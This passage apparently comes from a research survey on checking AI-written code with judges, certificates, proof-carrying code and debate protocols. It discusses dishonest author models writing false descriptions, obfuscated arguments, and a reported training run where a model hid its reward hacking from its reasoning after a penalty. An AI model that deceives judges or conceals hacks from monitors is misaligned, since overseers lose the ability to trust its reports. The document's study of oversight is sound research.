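The last row is not a fair forecast of results on new code, because the researchers knew the claims were false and chose facts to match the developers' intentions. The method also missed 7 of 50 published vulnerabilities, for which the agent did not produce a working demonstration in three rounds. Liu and colleagues stress that such a failure doesn't show the bug is absent.

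A template can require the judge to list its assumptions about missing code and check the important ones by looking up the code. For the C function above, one lookup settles the question. In a large codebase, however, each definition refers to more code, so the judge still has to make assumptions about code it hasn't seen.

#### Misread requirements and missing concepts

A judge can describe the code accurately and still compare it with the wrong requirement. Liu and colleagues give the example of a function that copies n characters from one place in memory to another, first to last. A model would probably assume that the two areas don't overlap, as with C's standard copying function. But the developer may have meant to allow overlap. If the destination starts one character after the source, the function overwrites each later character before copying it and fills the destination with repeats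 of the first.

More detail about the code won't correct a misread requirement. A template can include a step where the judge restates the requirement and gives the expected result for a few difficult inputs. The requirement's author can check these more easily than the code. Asking the same model to reread the requirement is a weaker safeguard, because it may repeat its mistake.

The judge may also lack the concept that a description needs. For example, a program might move a token diagonally, one square at a time, on an unlimited grid. The token starts in row 0, column 0, and the claim is that it never reaches row 0, column 1. This is true because every move changes both the row and the column by one, so their sum stays even. A judge that doesn't think of even and odd sums can describe the token's position after three passes, or after 300, without finding a reason that covers every pass.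 K-induction also fails here for every k, because a token that started on a square with an odd sum could avoid row 0, column 1 for any number of passes and then step onto it.

A template can prompt the judge to look for something that never changes, but it can't supply the idea of what that might be. Worked examples or training might, if they contain the right concept. Templates are therefore most useful against omissions their designers can foresee, such as unmentioned shared objects, missing termination arguments and unstated assumptions.

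### Detecting a fault without describing it

People often sense that something is wrong before they can explain what it is. If models can do the same, an overseer might catch some faults that the descriptions omit.

The clearest evidence concerns programs that never stop. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave models 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition and asked whether each one stops on every input. When a model answered no, it also had to provide a graph as proof. The graph's points are program states, its arrows are steps, and a cycle shows how the program can run forever. A separate verifier checked the graph.

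GPT-5 detected programs that can run forever with an F1 score of 0.97, but only 41.4% of its correct detections came with a valid proof. The share was 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 25% and 31% for the three other models. The verifier rejected graphs mainly for their content rather than their formatting, and GPT-5's graphs were all well formed.

The type of proof did make a difference. Sultan and colleagues also let models answer with a condition on the inputs, such as "x is negative and y is 0". If D is the set of inputs on which the program runs forever, and φ is the set of inputs that meet the condition, then

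$$\varphi\subseteq D\ \text{(sound)}\qquad \varphi\supseteq D\ \text{(complete)}\qquad \varphi=D\ \text{(exact)}$$

On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an exact condition in 87% of attempts and a valid graph in 80%. Two open models improved by similar amounts. A sound condition that covered only some of the bad inputs counted as wrong, even though one bad input is enough to show that a program can fail to stop. On 40 programs with products and squares in their conditions, Claude's share of exact answers fell to 77%.

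For some programs, the judges gave a valid condition but no valid graph, and for others they gave a valid graph but no valid condition. What a judge can describe therefore depends partly on the required format, and a template could offer more than one. GPT-5 and Claude also reasoned at length before answering, so they may have had a good informal explanation that they could not turn into a valid graph. The study shows that judges can detect errors without a formal proof, which is a weaker result than detecting them without any description.

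*Solver to System*, the study of physics programs mentioned earlier, examined informal explanations. The researchers had inserted faults such as a reversed sign, and the models could run each program after reading it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning, correctly rejected 120 of 128 faulty programs. In 31% of these rejections, its explanation named none of the real faults. Another model assessed the explanations, and it agreed with the study's human expert in 19 of the 20 cases that both reviewed.

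In one such failure, Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time without extended reasoning, ran a faulty simulation and accurately described how its results soon stopped being valid numbers. It correctly rejected the program but attributed the problem to the calculation of a wave's speed, which was fine. The actual fault was a reversed subtraction elsewhere.

A judge that rejects nearly everything will also make many correct rejections without finding the fault, but this does not seem to be the main reason Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning did so. After running the programs, it gave the faulty version a higher validity score than the sound version in only 6% of pairs. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash named at least one real fault in every correct rejection, so the gap between verdict and explanation may shrink as models improve, at least for short programs with obvious symptoms.

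#### Reading the model's internal activations

An overseer can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, instead of relying on its words. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from these numbers whether a program was correct. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote up to ten solutions to each of several hundred contest problems. The models then judged their own solutions with a single "yes" or "no", without written reasoning.

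The score here is the chance that the probe ranks a correct program above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers calculated it across all programs and also for pairs of programs that solve the same problem. They took the activations at three different moments:

| Moment | Qwen3-Coder, all programs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all programs | gpt-oss, same problem |
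|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| After writing the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| When asked for a verdict | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the probe's score near 0.89 overstates how well it detects faults, because it scored equally well before the model had written the program. The probe had mostly learned to recognize problems that the model tends to get wrong, and it could hardly tell a right solution from a wrong one for the same problem.

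The probe for gpt-oss ranked solutions to the same problem correctly about 77% of the time when the model was asked for a verdict, so the activations did contain information about the particular program. The figure fell to 61% when Campos and colleagues trained the probe on one programming language and tested it on another.

Nobody asked gpt-oss to describe the faults, so we can't conclude that it knew about faults it could not describe. In a smaller test with 498 programs, the researchers let it reason before answering, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong programs, rose from 62.4% to 67.8%. The same ranking score, taken from the model's probability of answering "yes", rose from 0.68 to 0.73. The probes did better on programs in the languages they were trained on, which suggests that a model's activations can contain evidence that doesn't reach its written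 answer. Without knowing what that evidence is, an overseer can't tell whether it concerns a fault or just a hard problem.

### When only described faults count

Certificates and gates make it tempting to ignore any objection that the judge can't support. In the competition that Sultan and colleagues used, for example, a correct warning that a program can run forever earns a point if it has a valid proof and otherwise earns nothing, the same as answering "unknown".

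Based on the published rates, about 801 of the programs could run forever. GPT-5 correctly flagged roughly 787 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 others, but it had a valid proof for only about 326 of the correct warnings. An overseer who ignored every warning without a valid proof would therefore avoid about 25 false alarms but lose around 460 correct warnings.

False warnings would outnumber correct ones if faults were rare. If GPT-5 had the same error rates on 10,000 programs, 100 of which could run forever, it would give about 98 correct warnings, 41 of them with proofs, and about 165 false ones. Only about one in four of the unproven warnings would be correct, which is too few to justify rejecting programs automatically. But that is still far higher than the 1% of all the programs that could run forever, so each warning would justify a closer look.

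If a judge must support every acceptance with a description, gaps in its descriptions tend to make it stricter. If it must also support every rejection with one, it lets through faults that it can detect but not describe. In training, the author model could then lose reward for faults that fit the description template and keep it for those that don't, so its remaining mistakes would increasingly be ones that the judge cannot report. This could happen even if the author model never tries to deceive the judge.

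Accepting every vague suspicion would also be a mistake. Jin and Chen found that judges often rejected correct programs for unspecified logic errors, and Qwen3-Coder's probe shows that an apparent signal of correctness can mostly reflect difficulty. A reasonable compromise is to record an unexplained objection separately and let it trigger a check that takes more work, such as new tests, a second judge with a different template, or a human review. The overseer should also record which objections prove correct. If many of those involve the same kind of fault, the template probably needs a new question.

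## Who writes the descriptions when the code's author is not trusted

In most of the methods so far, the judge writes the descriptions. Turing wanted the programmer to write them, since the programmer already knows what each part of a routine should do. An AI author may also know its program best, but it may be mistaken, or it may want the judge to accept a faulty program. Another possibility is to let a second model challenge the author's claims in front of the judge. These arrangements divide the work differently:

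| Who describes the program | Who does the hard work | How a wrong program can get through |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | The judge, which has to work out every loop description itself | The author writes code that the judge tends to misdescribe |
| The author | The author, while the judge only checks each step | The descriptions are true but omit the fault, or they are false and the judge doesn't notice |
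| The author, with a critic | Both models, while the judge settles one small point | The critic makes the same mistake as the author, or can't locate the fault |

Text that the author controls can sway the judge no matter who writes the descriptions. Even a judge that writes its own descriptions reads the author's comments and variable names.

### When the judge writes the descriptions

An author can't put a false statement directly into descriptions that the judge writes. But a judge that knows the requirement may describe what the program should do instead of what it does. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, try to prevent this by hiding the requirement for part of the process. Their system, RETRACE, examines a patch together with the agent's trajectory, which is the record of what the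 agent read, thought and did while fixing a bug. It has three stages:

1. A model sees the bug report and the trajectory but not the patch. It reconstructs the evidence the agent relied on, the agent's reasoning and the repair the agent intended.
2. The model sees the patch and the trajectory but not the bug report. It works out what problem the patch seems to solve.
3. The model compares that problem with the bug report, and the patch with the intended repair. It then either submits the patch or tells the agent what to revise.

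Suppose a user reports that exported files leave out products with a price of 0. The program can export both spreadsheets and web pages, but the patch only fixes spreadsheets. A judge that reads the report first may see the right kind of change and accept the patch. A model that sees only the patch would infer that the problem was with spreadsheets, and comparing that inference with the report would show that the patch is incomplete.

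The researchers tested RETRACE on SWE-bench Verified with two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. They compared it with ordinary self-review, in which the model checks its patch against the bug report and can revise it up to three times. The table gives the number of bugs fixed.

| Agent and model | No review | Self-review | RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 281 of 500 | 274 | 316 |
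| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 379 of 500 | 370 | 397 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini | 45 of 120 | 64 | 68 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 75 of 120 | 77 | 84 |

RETRACE did best in every row, although self-review had a similar computing budget. With OpenHands, it beat self-review by only four and seven bugs. Those differences could be due to chance, and each setting was run only once.

The researchers also tested the stages separately on 120 bugs, using mini-SWE-agent and GPT-5 mini. The agent fixed 60 bugs without review, 68 with either stage alone, and 73 with the full system. The full system fixed seven bugs that neither stage fixed alone, but it missed eight that at least one stage had fixed. Part of the difference between 68 and 73 may therefore be random variation.

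These results count repaired bugs, so they don't show how often RETRACE accepts a wrong patch or rejects a right one. They also assume an honest agent, because the agent writes the trajectory and a dishonest one could fill it with misleading reasons. RETRACE's partial defense is that the model should go by the patch when it conflicts with the trajectory. But the same model writes the patch and checks it, so it may miss the same errors both times. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest using a different model as the checker.

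### When the author supplies them

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), shows how to use an author's descriptions without trusting the author. His problem was how an operating system could safely run a stranger's machine code at full speed. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations that the code may perform and the precondition for each one. For example, code may read a memory location only if its address is valid. The procedure then has four steps:

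1. The author writes the code and adds a description at certain points, including one for every loop.
2. The author uses ordinary software to turn the code, the descriptions and the policy into a single logical formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula has a proof, the code obeys the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
4. The recipient calculates the formula again from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes exactly this formula.

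The formula has one part for each description:

$$\mathrm{VC}=\forall r.\ \bigwedge_{i\in \mathrm{Inv}}\bigl(\mathrm{Inv}_i\Rightarrow \mathrm{VC}_{i+1}\bigr)$$

Here r stands for the contents of the machine's registers and memory, and Inv is the set of points with a description. Invᵢ is the description at point i. VCᵢ₊₁ is the condition that must hold just after point i for the code to reach the next description, or the end, without breaking the policy, and for that description, or the postcondition, to be true there. The software calculates VCᵢ₊₁ by working backwards through the instructions, as Hoare's assignment rule does.

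The code's author does the hard work of finding loop invariants and a proof. The recipient needs only a simple checker, whose core rules fit in a couple of pages of code. A false description doesn't help the author, because the formula the author must prove will then have no proof. If someone alters the code or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered code is still safe.

The weakness is that the proof covers only what the policy mentions. One of Necula's examples is a function that adds up the numbers in a list. Its loop invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer, and its postcondition is that the result is an integer. The proof shows that the function reads only valid memory and, if it finishes, returns an integer. It doesn't show that the integer is the sum, so a function that always returned 0 could also have a valid proof. To rule that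 out, someone would have to write the full requirement in logic.

An overseer could put similar conditions on the actions of an AI agent. For example, a rule might allow an agent to delete a folder only if the agent created it during the current task, and require all other files to be unchanged afterwards. The overseer's own software would have to record who created each folder, since an agent could otherwise meet the precondition by falsely claiming to have created the folder. A rule that restricted only deletion, with no condition on other files, would still let an agent destroy a file's contents by overwriting them.

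When the descriptions are in English, a model has to take the place of the proof checker. It must treat each description as a claim and decide whether the next one follows from it and the code between them. This should be easier than writing the descriptions, because the judge only has to check a loop invariant, not discover one. But a judge that accepts the author's descriptions as facts is worse off than one that has only the code. HoarePrompt's final prompt doesn't warn that comments may be false, so it would be unsuitable for comments by an untrusted author.

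### Descriptions produced by fixed rules

Software can also produce most of the descriptions directly from the code, which leaves the author and the judge less room for error. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for human reviewers, including people who can't program. It uses fixed grammatical rules to translate Python into structured English. For example, a precondition appears as "At this point, assume that unsorted_score_list.length > 0".

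Where a literal translation would be hard to read, as with calls to outside libraries, a language model writes a short phrase instead. A model then compares the translation with the user's original request and prompts the user about likely mismatches. Once the user approves the text, a tool called a bounded model checker searches, up to a fixed limit, for inputs that violate the stated conditions.

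The researchers studied faulty programs by two models to find out how many bugs such a translation can reveal. Experienced programmers judged that 156 of 191 bugs in DeepSeek V4 Flash's programs and 169 of 203 in Claude Opus 4.7's were visible in the English version. Nearly half of the visible bugs arose because the request left something open and the model guessed. Most of the hidden bugs came from details of Python and its libraries, such as how a function treats its arguments.

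In the main experiment, language models that could see a correct solution played the users. Their feedback raised the share of correct programs from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark. They could only answer the system's questions, but they knew the intended behavior much more exactly than most people would. A smaller study used eight people, four of them with little programming experience, on eight tasks. Their success rate was between the simulated results for the two models tested. The first program was wrong in every task, so the study can't show how often the participants would have objected to correct code.

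A dishonest author would still have some control over the text. The translation keeps the author's variable names, so a name like `best_so_far` can mislead a reader of the English version too. The model that writes the code also summarizes complicated algorithms as preconditions and postconditions, so that users don't have to read every step. If these conditions left out part of the requirement, as "the list is in ascending order" does for a sorting program, a user might approve a faulty program that also passes the model checker.

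### Settling a dispute by halving

A judge that checks an author's account may have to check every step, and a long computation can have millions of them. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, show how a referee can avoid this with the help of a second party. In their setting, a client with a weak computer gives the same task to several servers. If at least one server is honest, the client is sure to find the right answer. With two parties and a computation of T steps, the procedure works like this:

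1. The parties agree on the program and its input but give different results after T steps.
2. The referee asks each party to commit to the state halfway through. A commitment is a short fingerprint of the whole state, calculated so that nobody can in practice find another state with the same fingerprint.
3. If the fingerprints match, the parties first diverge somewhere in the second half. If they differ, there is a divergence in the first half.
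4. The referee repeats this on the disputed half until only one step is left.
5. The parties now agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it. The referee carries out the step and sees who is wrong.

The procedure's loop invariant is that the parties agree at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree at its end. Each round halves the stretch, so the referee needs about log₂ T rounds for a computation of T steps, or 20 rounds for a million steps.

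For example, suppose the earlier program, which doubles x on every pass and keeps only the last digit, runs for eight passes, each counted as one step. The author claims that the result is 2⁸ = 256, and the critic claims that it is 6.

| Round | State in question | Author's value of x | Critic's value of x | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After pass 4 | 16 | 6 | Passes 1 to 4 |
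| 2 | After pass 2 | 4 | 4 | Passes 3 and 4 |
| 3 | After pass 3 | 8 | 8 | Pass 4 |

The referee then performs pass 4. Twice 8 is 16, and its last digit is 6, so the critic is right. The author couldn't have avoided detection by giving the correct value after pass 4, because the dispute would have moved to passes 5 to 8, where the author would have needed a false step to reach 256.

Canetti and colleagues built a working version for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. *Verde* (2025) applies the same method to machine learning, where a customer who pays another company to train or run a model may want to check the company's work.

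Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, adapt the idea to AI models whose work depends on human judgment. In one version of their procedure, the author describes the state at the midpoint of the computation, and the critic chooses which half to dispute. If the computation takes T steps and uses memory S, an honest model needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and the judge needs time proportional to S log T. The number of human judgments does not depend on T. In another version, the author writes out every step, the critic points to one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that one.

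Halving settles disagreements about what a program does on a given input. The critic still has to find an input on which the program fails, and the two sides may disagree about what the correct output is under the requirement.

A dispute about code can follow the same pattern in ordinary language. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a critic claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function to defend it. The critic then disputes one step, a library call, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system uses a different version. A human judge can settle the matter by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

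### Why the wording has to be exact

Halving works because each party commits to one definite state. A vague English description may fit several states, so its writer can mean one state in the first half of the argument and another in the second.

The earlier program with the 3-by-3 grid shows how this can defeat an honest critic. All three rows are the same list, so setting one cell to 1 gives a total of 3. Suppose the author claims that the total is 1 and describes the state after the first line as "a 3-by-3 grid of zeros". The critic has to dispute one of two claims:

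- The first line produces a 3-by-3 grid of zeros.
- Starting from a 3-by-3 grid of zeros, the other two lines give a total of 1.

The first claim is true, and so is the second if the grid has three separate rows, as most readers would assume. A judge who sees only the disputed claim would therefore probably decide for the author, whichever claim is disputed, even though the conclusion is false. Exact states would prevent this, because a grid with one shared row has a different fingerprint from a grid with three separate rows.

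One remedy is to let the critic ask questions before choosing a half. If the critic asks whether the three rows are the same list, "yes" makes the second claim false and "no" makes the first one false. The author might try to change its answer depending on which half is in dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe a safeguard called cross-examination, in which the judge or the critic questions separate copies of the author that can't communicate, making it hard for a dishonest author to keep its answers consistent. The critic still has to think of the right question.

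### Obfuscated arguments

An author can also make an argument precise but too hard to check. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a dishonest author splits a claim into subclaims so difficult that an honest critic can't find the false one, even if both sides know it exists. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note that such arguments appeared naturally in earlier debate experiments, which Barnes described in 2020.

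Exact halving avoids the problem because an honest critic can run the computation and compare every state. A critic who has a failing input can do the same with code. The problem remains when the author claims that a program works on all inputs and the critic doubts this but can't find a failing input.

The 2023 procedure avoids the problem by requiring the author to write out a complete argument that a person could check. For a large change to a codebase, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The 2025 paper proposes prover-estimator debate, an alternative that takes less work. The author splits the claim into subclaims, and the critic only has to estimate the probability that each one is true. The author must then choose an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

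Suppose an author's argument depends on 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. In an ordinary debate, a critic who had to pick the false one would succeed only 1% of the time. In prover-estimator debate, the critic can instead give each subclaim a 99% probability of being true. These estimates imply that one of the 100 is probably false, so they don't support the author's conclusion. To win, the author has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which an author who can't tell the subclaims apart can't do on average. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove that an honest critic can win on average against a dishonest author with a comparable amount of computation.

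The cost is that some correct arguments also fail. If all 100 subclaims are true, a dishonest critic can still put each one at 99%. Every estimate is only one percentage point too low, which may be too small an error for the author to demonstrate. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest author only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. (A revision from July 2026 corrects the paper's original definition of stability, which had led to an error in the main theorem.)

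A long chain of state descriptions looks unstable in this sense, because one false description can break it. A prover-estimator debate could therefore reject many correct programs that come with such a chain. In the paper's example for code, the code's author instead supplies so many tests that the program is probably right even if the critic doubts each one. An author could make descriptions more stable by giving several independent reasons for the same conclusion.

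### Doing without a critic

Every form of debate depends on the critic to dispute the author's mistakes. If the critic makes the same mistake as the author, the two agree and the mistake goes unchallenged. This is a real risk when both are copies of one model, because a model's errors on similar programs tend to be related. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, also object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful.

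They offer procedures with a single author for two special cases. In the more practical one, the computation has to be *robust*, which means that its result stays the same even if a small share ε of the outside judgments it relies on are wrong. A false result then requires more than this share of wrong judgments, so the judge can check a random sample. If the sample contains q judgments, the chance of finding at least one wrong one is at least about

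$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^q$$

With ε = 1%, a sample of 300 would find an error about 95% of the time. Chen, Kalai and Xi need additional techniques to stop the author from changing the record after learning which judgments the judge will check.

Ordinary programs are seldom robust in this way, since one wrong comparison can change the result. If one of a million descriptions is false and the verdict depends on it, a random sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. Repeatedly halving the set of descriptions to be searched finds it in 20 rounds if there is an honest critic.

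### What a penalty teaches the author

An author model that learns from the judge's verdicts may learn what to leave out of its descriptions. Suppose it writes the faulty maximum-product program, in which `best_so_far` is still the first element of the list after the loop. The judge will probably reject the program if the model describes this accurately, but may accept it if the model writes that `best_so_far` holds the largest product so far. Training that rewards acceptance then favors the false description, even if nobody intended to reward dishonesty.

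A simple calculation shows how reliable the checks would have to be. Suppose an accurate description of a faulty program earns a reward of 0. A false description earns 1 if the judge misses it, and costs a penalty c if the judge detects it, which happens with probability d. On average, the false description earns

$$(1-d)-dc$$

A false description has a negative expected payoff only if c is greater than (1 − d)/d, where d is the probability that the judge detects it and c is the penalty for being caught, as a multiple of the gain from going undetected. If the judge detects half of all false descriptions, any penalty above 1 is enough. If it detects a fifth, the penalty has to be above 4. But honest authors also receive large penalties whenever the judge mistakes a true description for a false one.

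Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a penalty that had a similar effect on a model's written reasoning. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the reasoning too. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

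In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The run involved a model's reasoning rather than descriptions written for a judge, but the incentive is much the same. An overseer could have the judge base the reward only on the code and the judge's own descriptions, and have a separate monitor check the author's notes for problems. The author's notes can't be kept out of the reward when they are part of the evidence for the program, as in proof-carrying code. The overseer then has to make sure that false descriptions are rejected, which a proof checker does reliably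 and a language model does not.

Keeping the notes out of the reward may not keep them informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that developers commonly use one advanced AI agent to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. The institute's pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

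### Weaker judges and stronger authors

Overseers may have to rely on a judge that is less capable than the author, for example when the most capable model is the one being trained. An author's descriptions could be especially useful to a weaker judge because they could spare it the hardest part of the analysis, while a certificate may add little when the judge is already strong. But the judge must be able to use the descriptions, and the smallest model in the maximum-product test mostly couldn't.

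Some debate experiments use judges weaker than the debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 as showing some positive signs that debate makes judgments more accurate. One of them, by Kenton and colleagues, had a weaker model judge strong debaters and included questions about code. But the debaters argued in ordinary prose and didn't have to commit to claims about a program's states.

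The closest test of readable descriptions is by Yuan and colleagues, who had people with little programming experience review code by GPT-5.4, a much better programmer. Only four such people took part, and the model had no incentive to deceive them. HoarePrompt's experiments used programs by human contestants, and RETRACE used the same model as author and checker.

A more direct test would reward a strong author for getting incorrect programs past a weaker judge. The judge would assess the same programs with its own descriptions, with the author's, and after a dispute with a critic. Researchers could then compare how many bugs the judge missed in each case at the same rate of false rejections.
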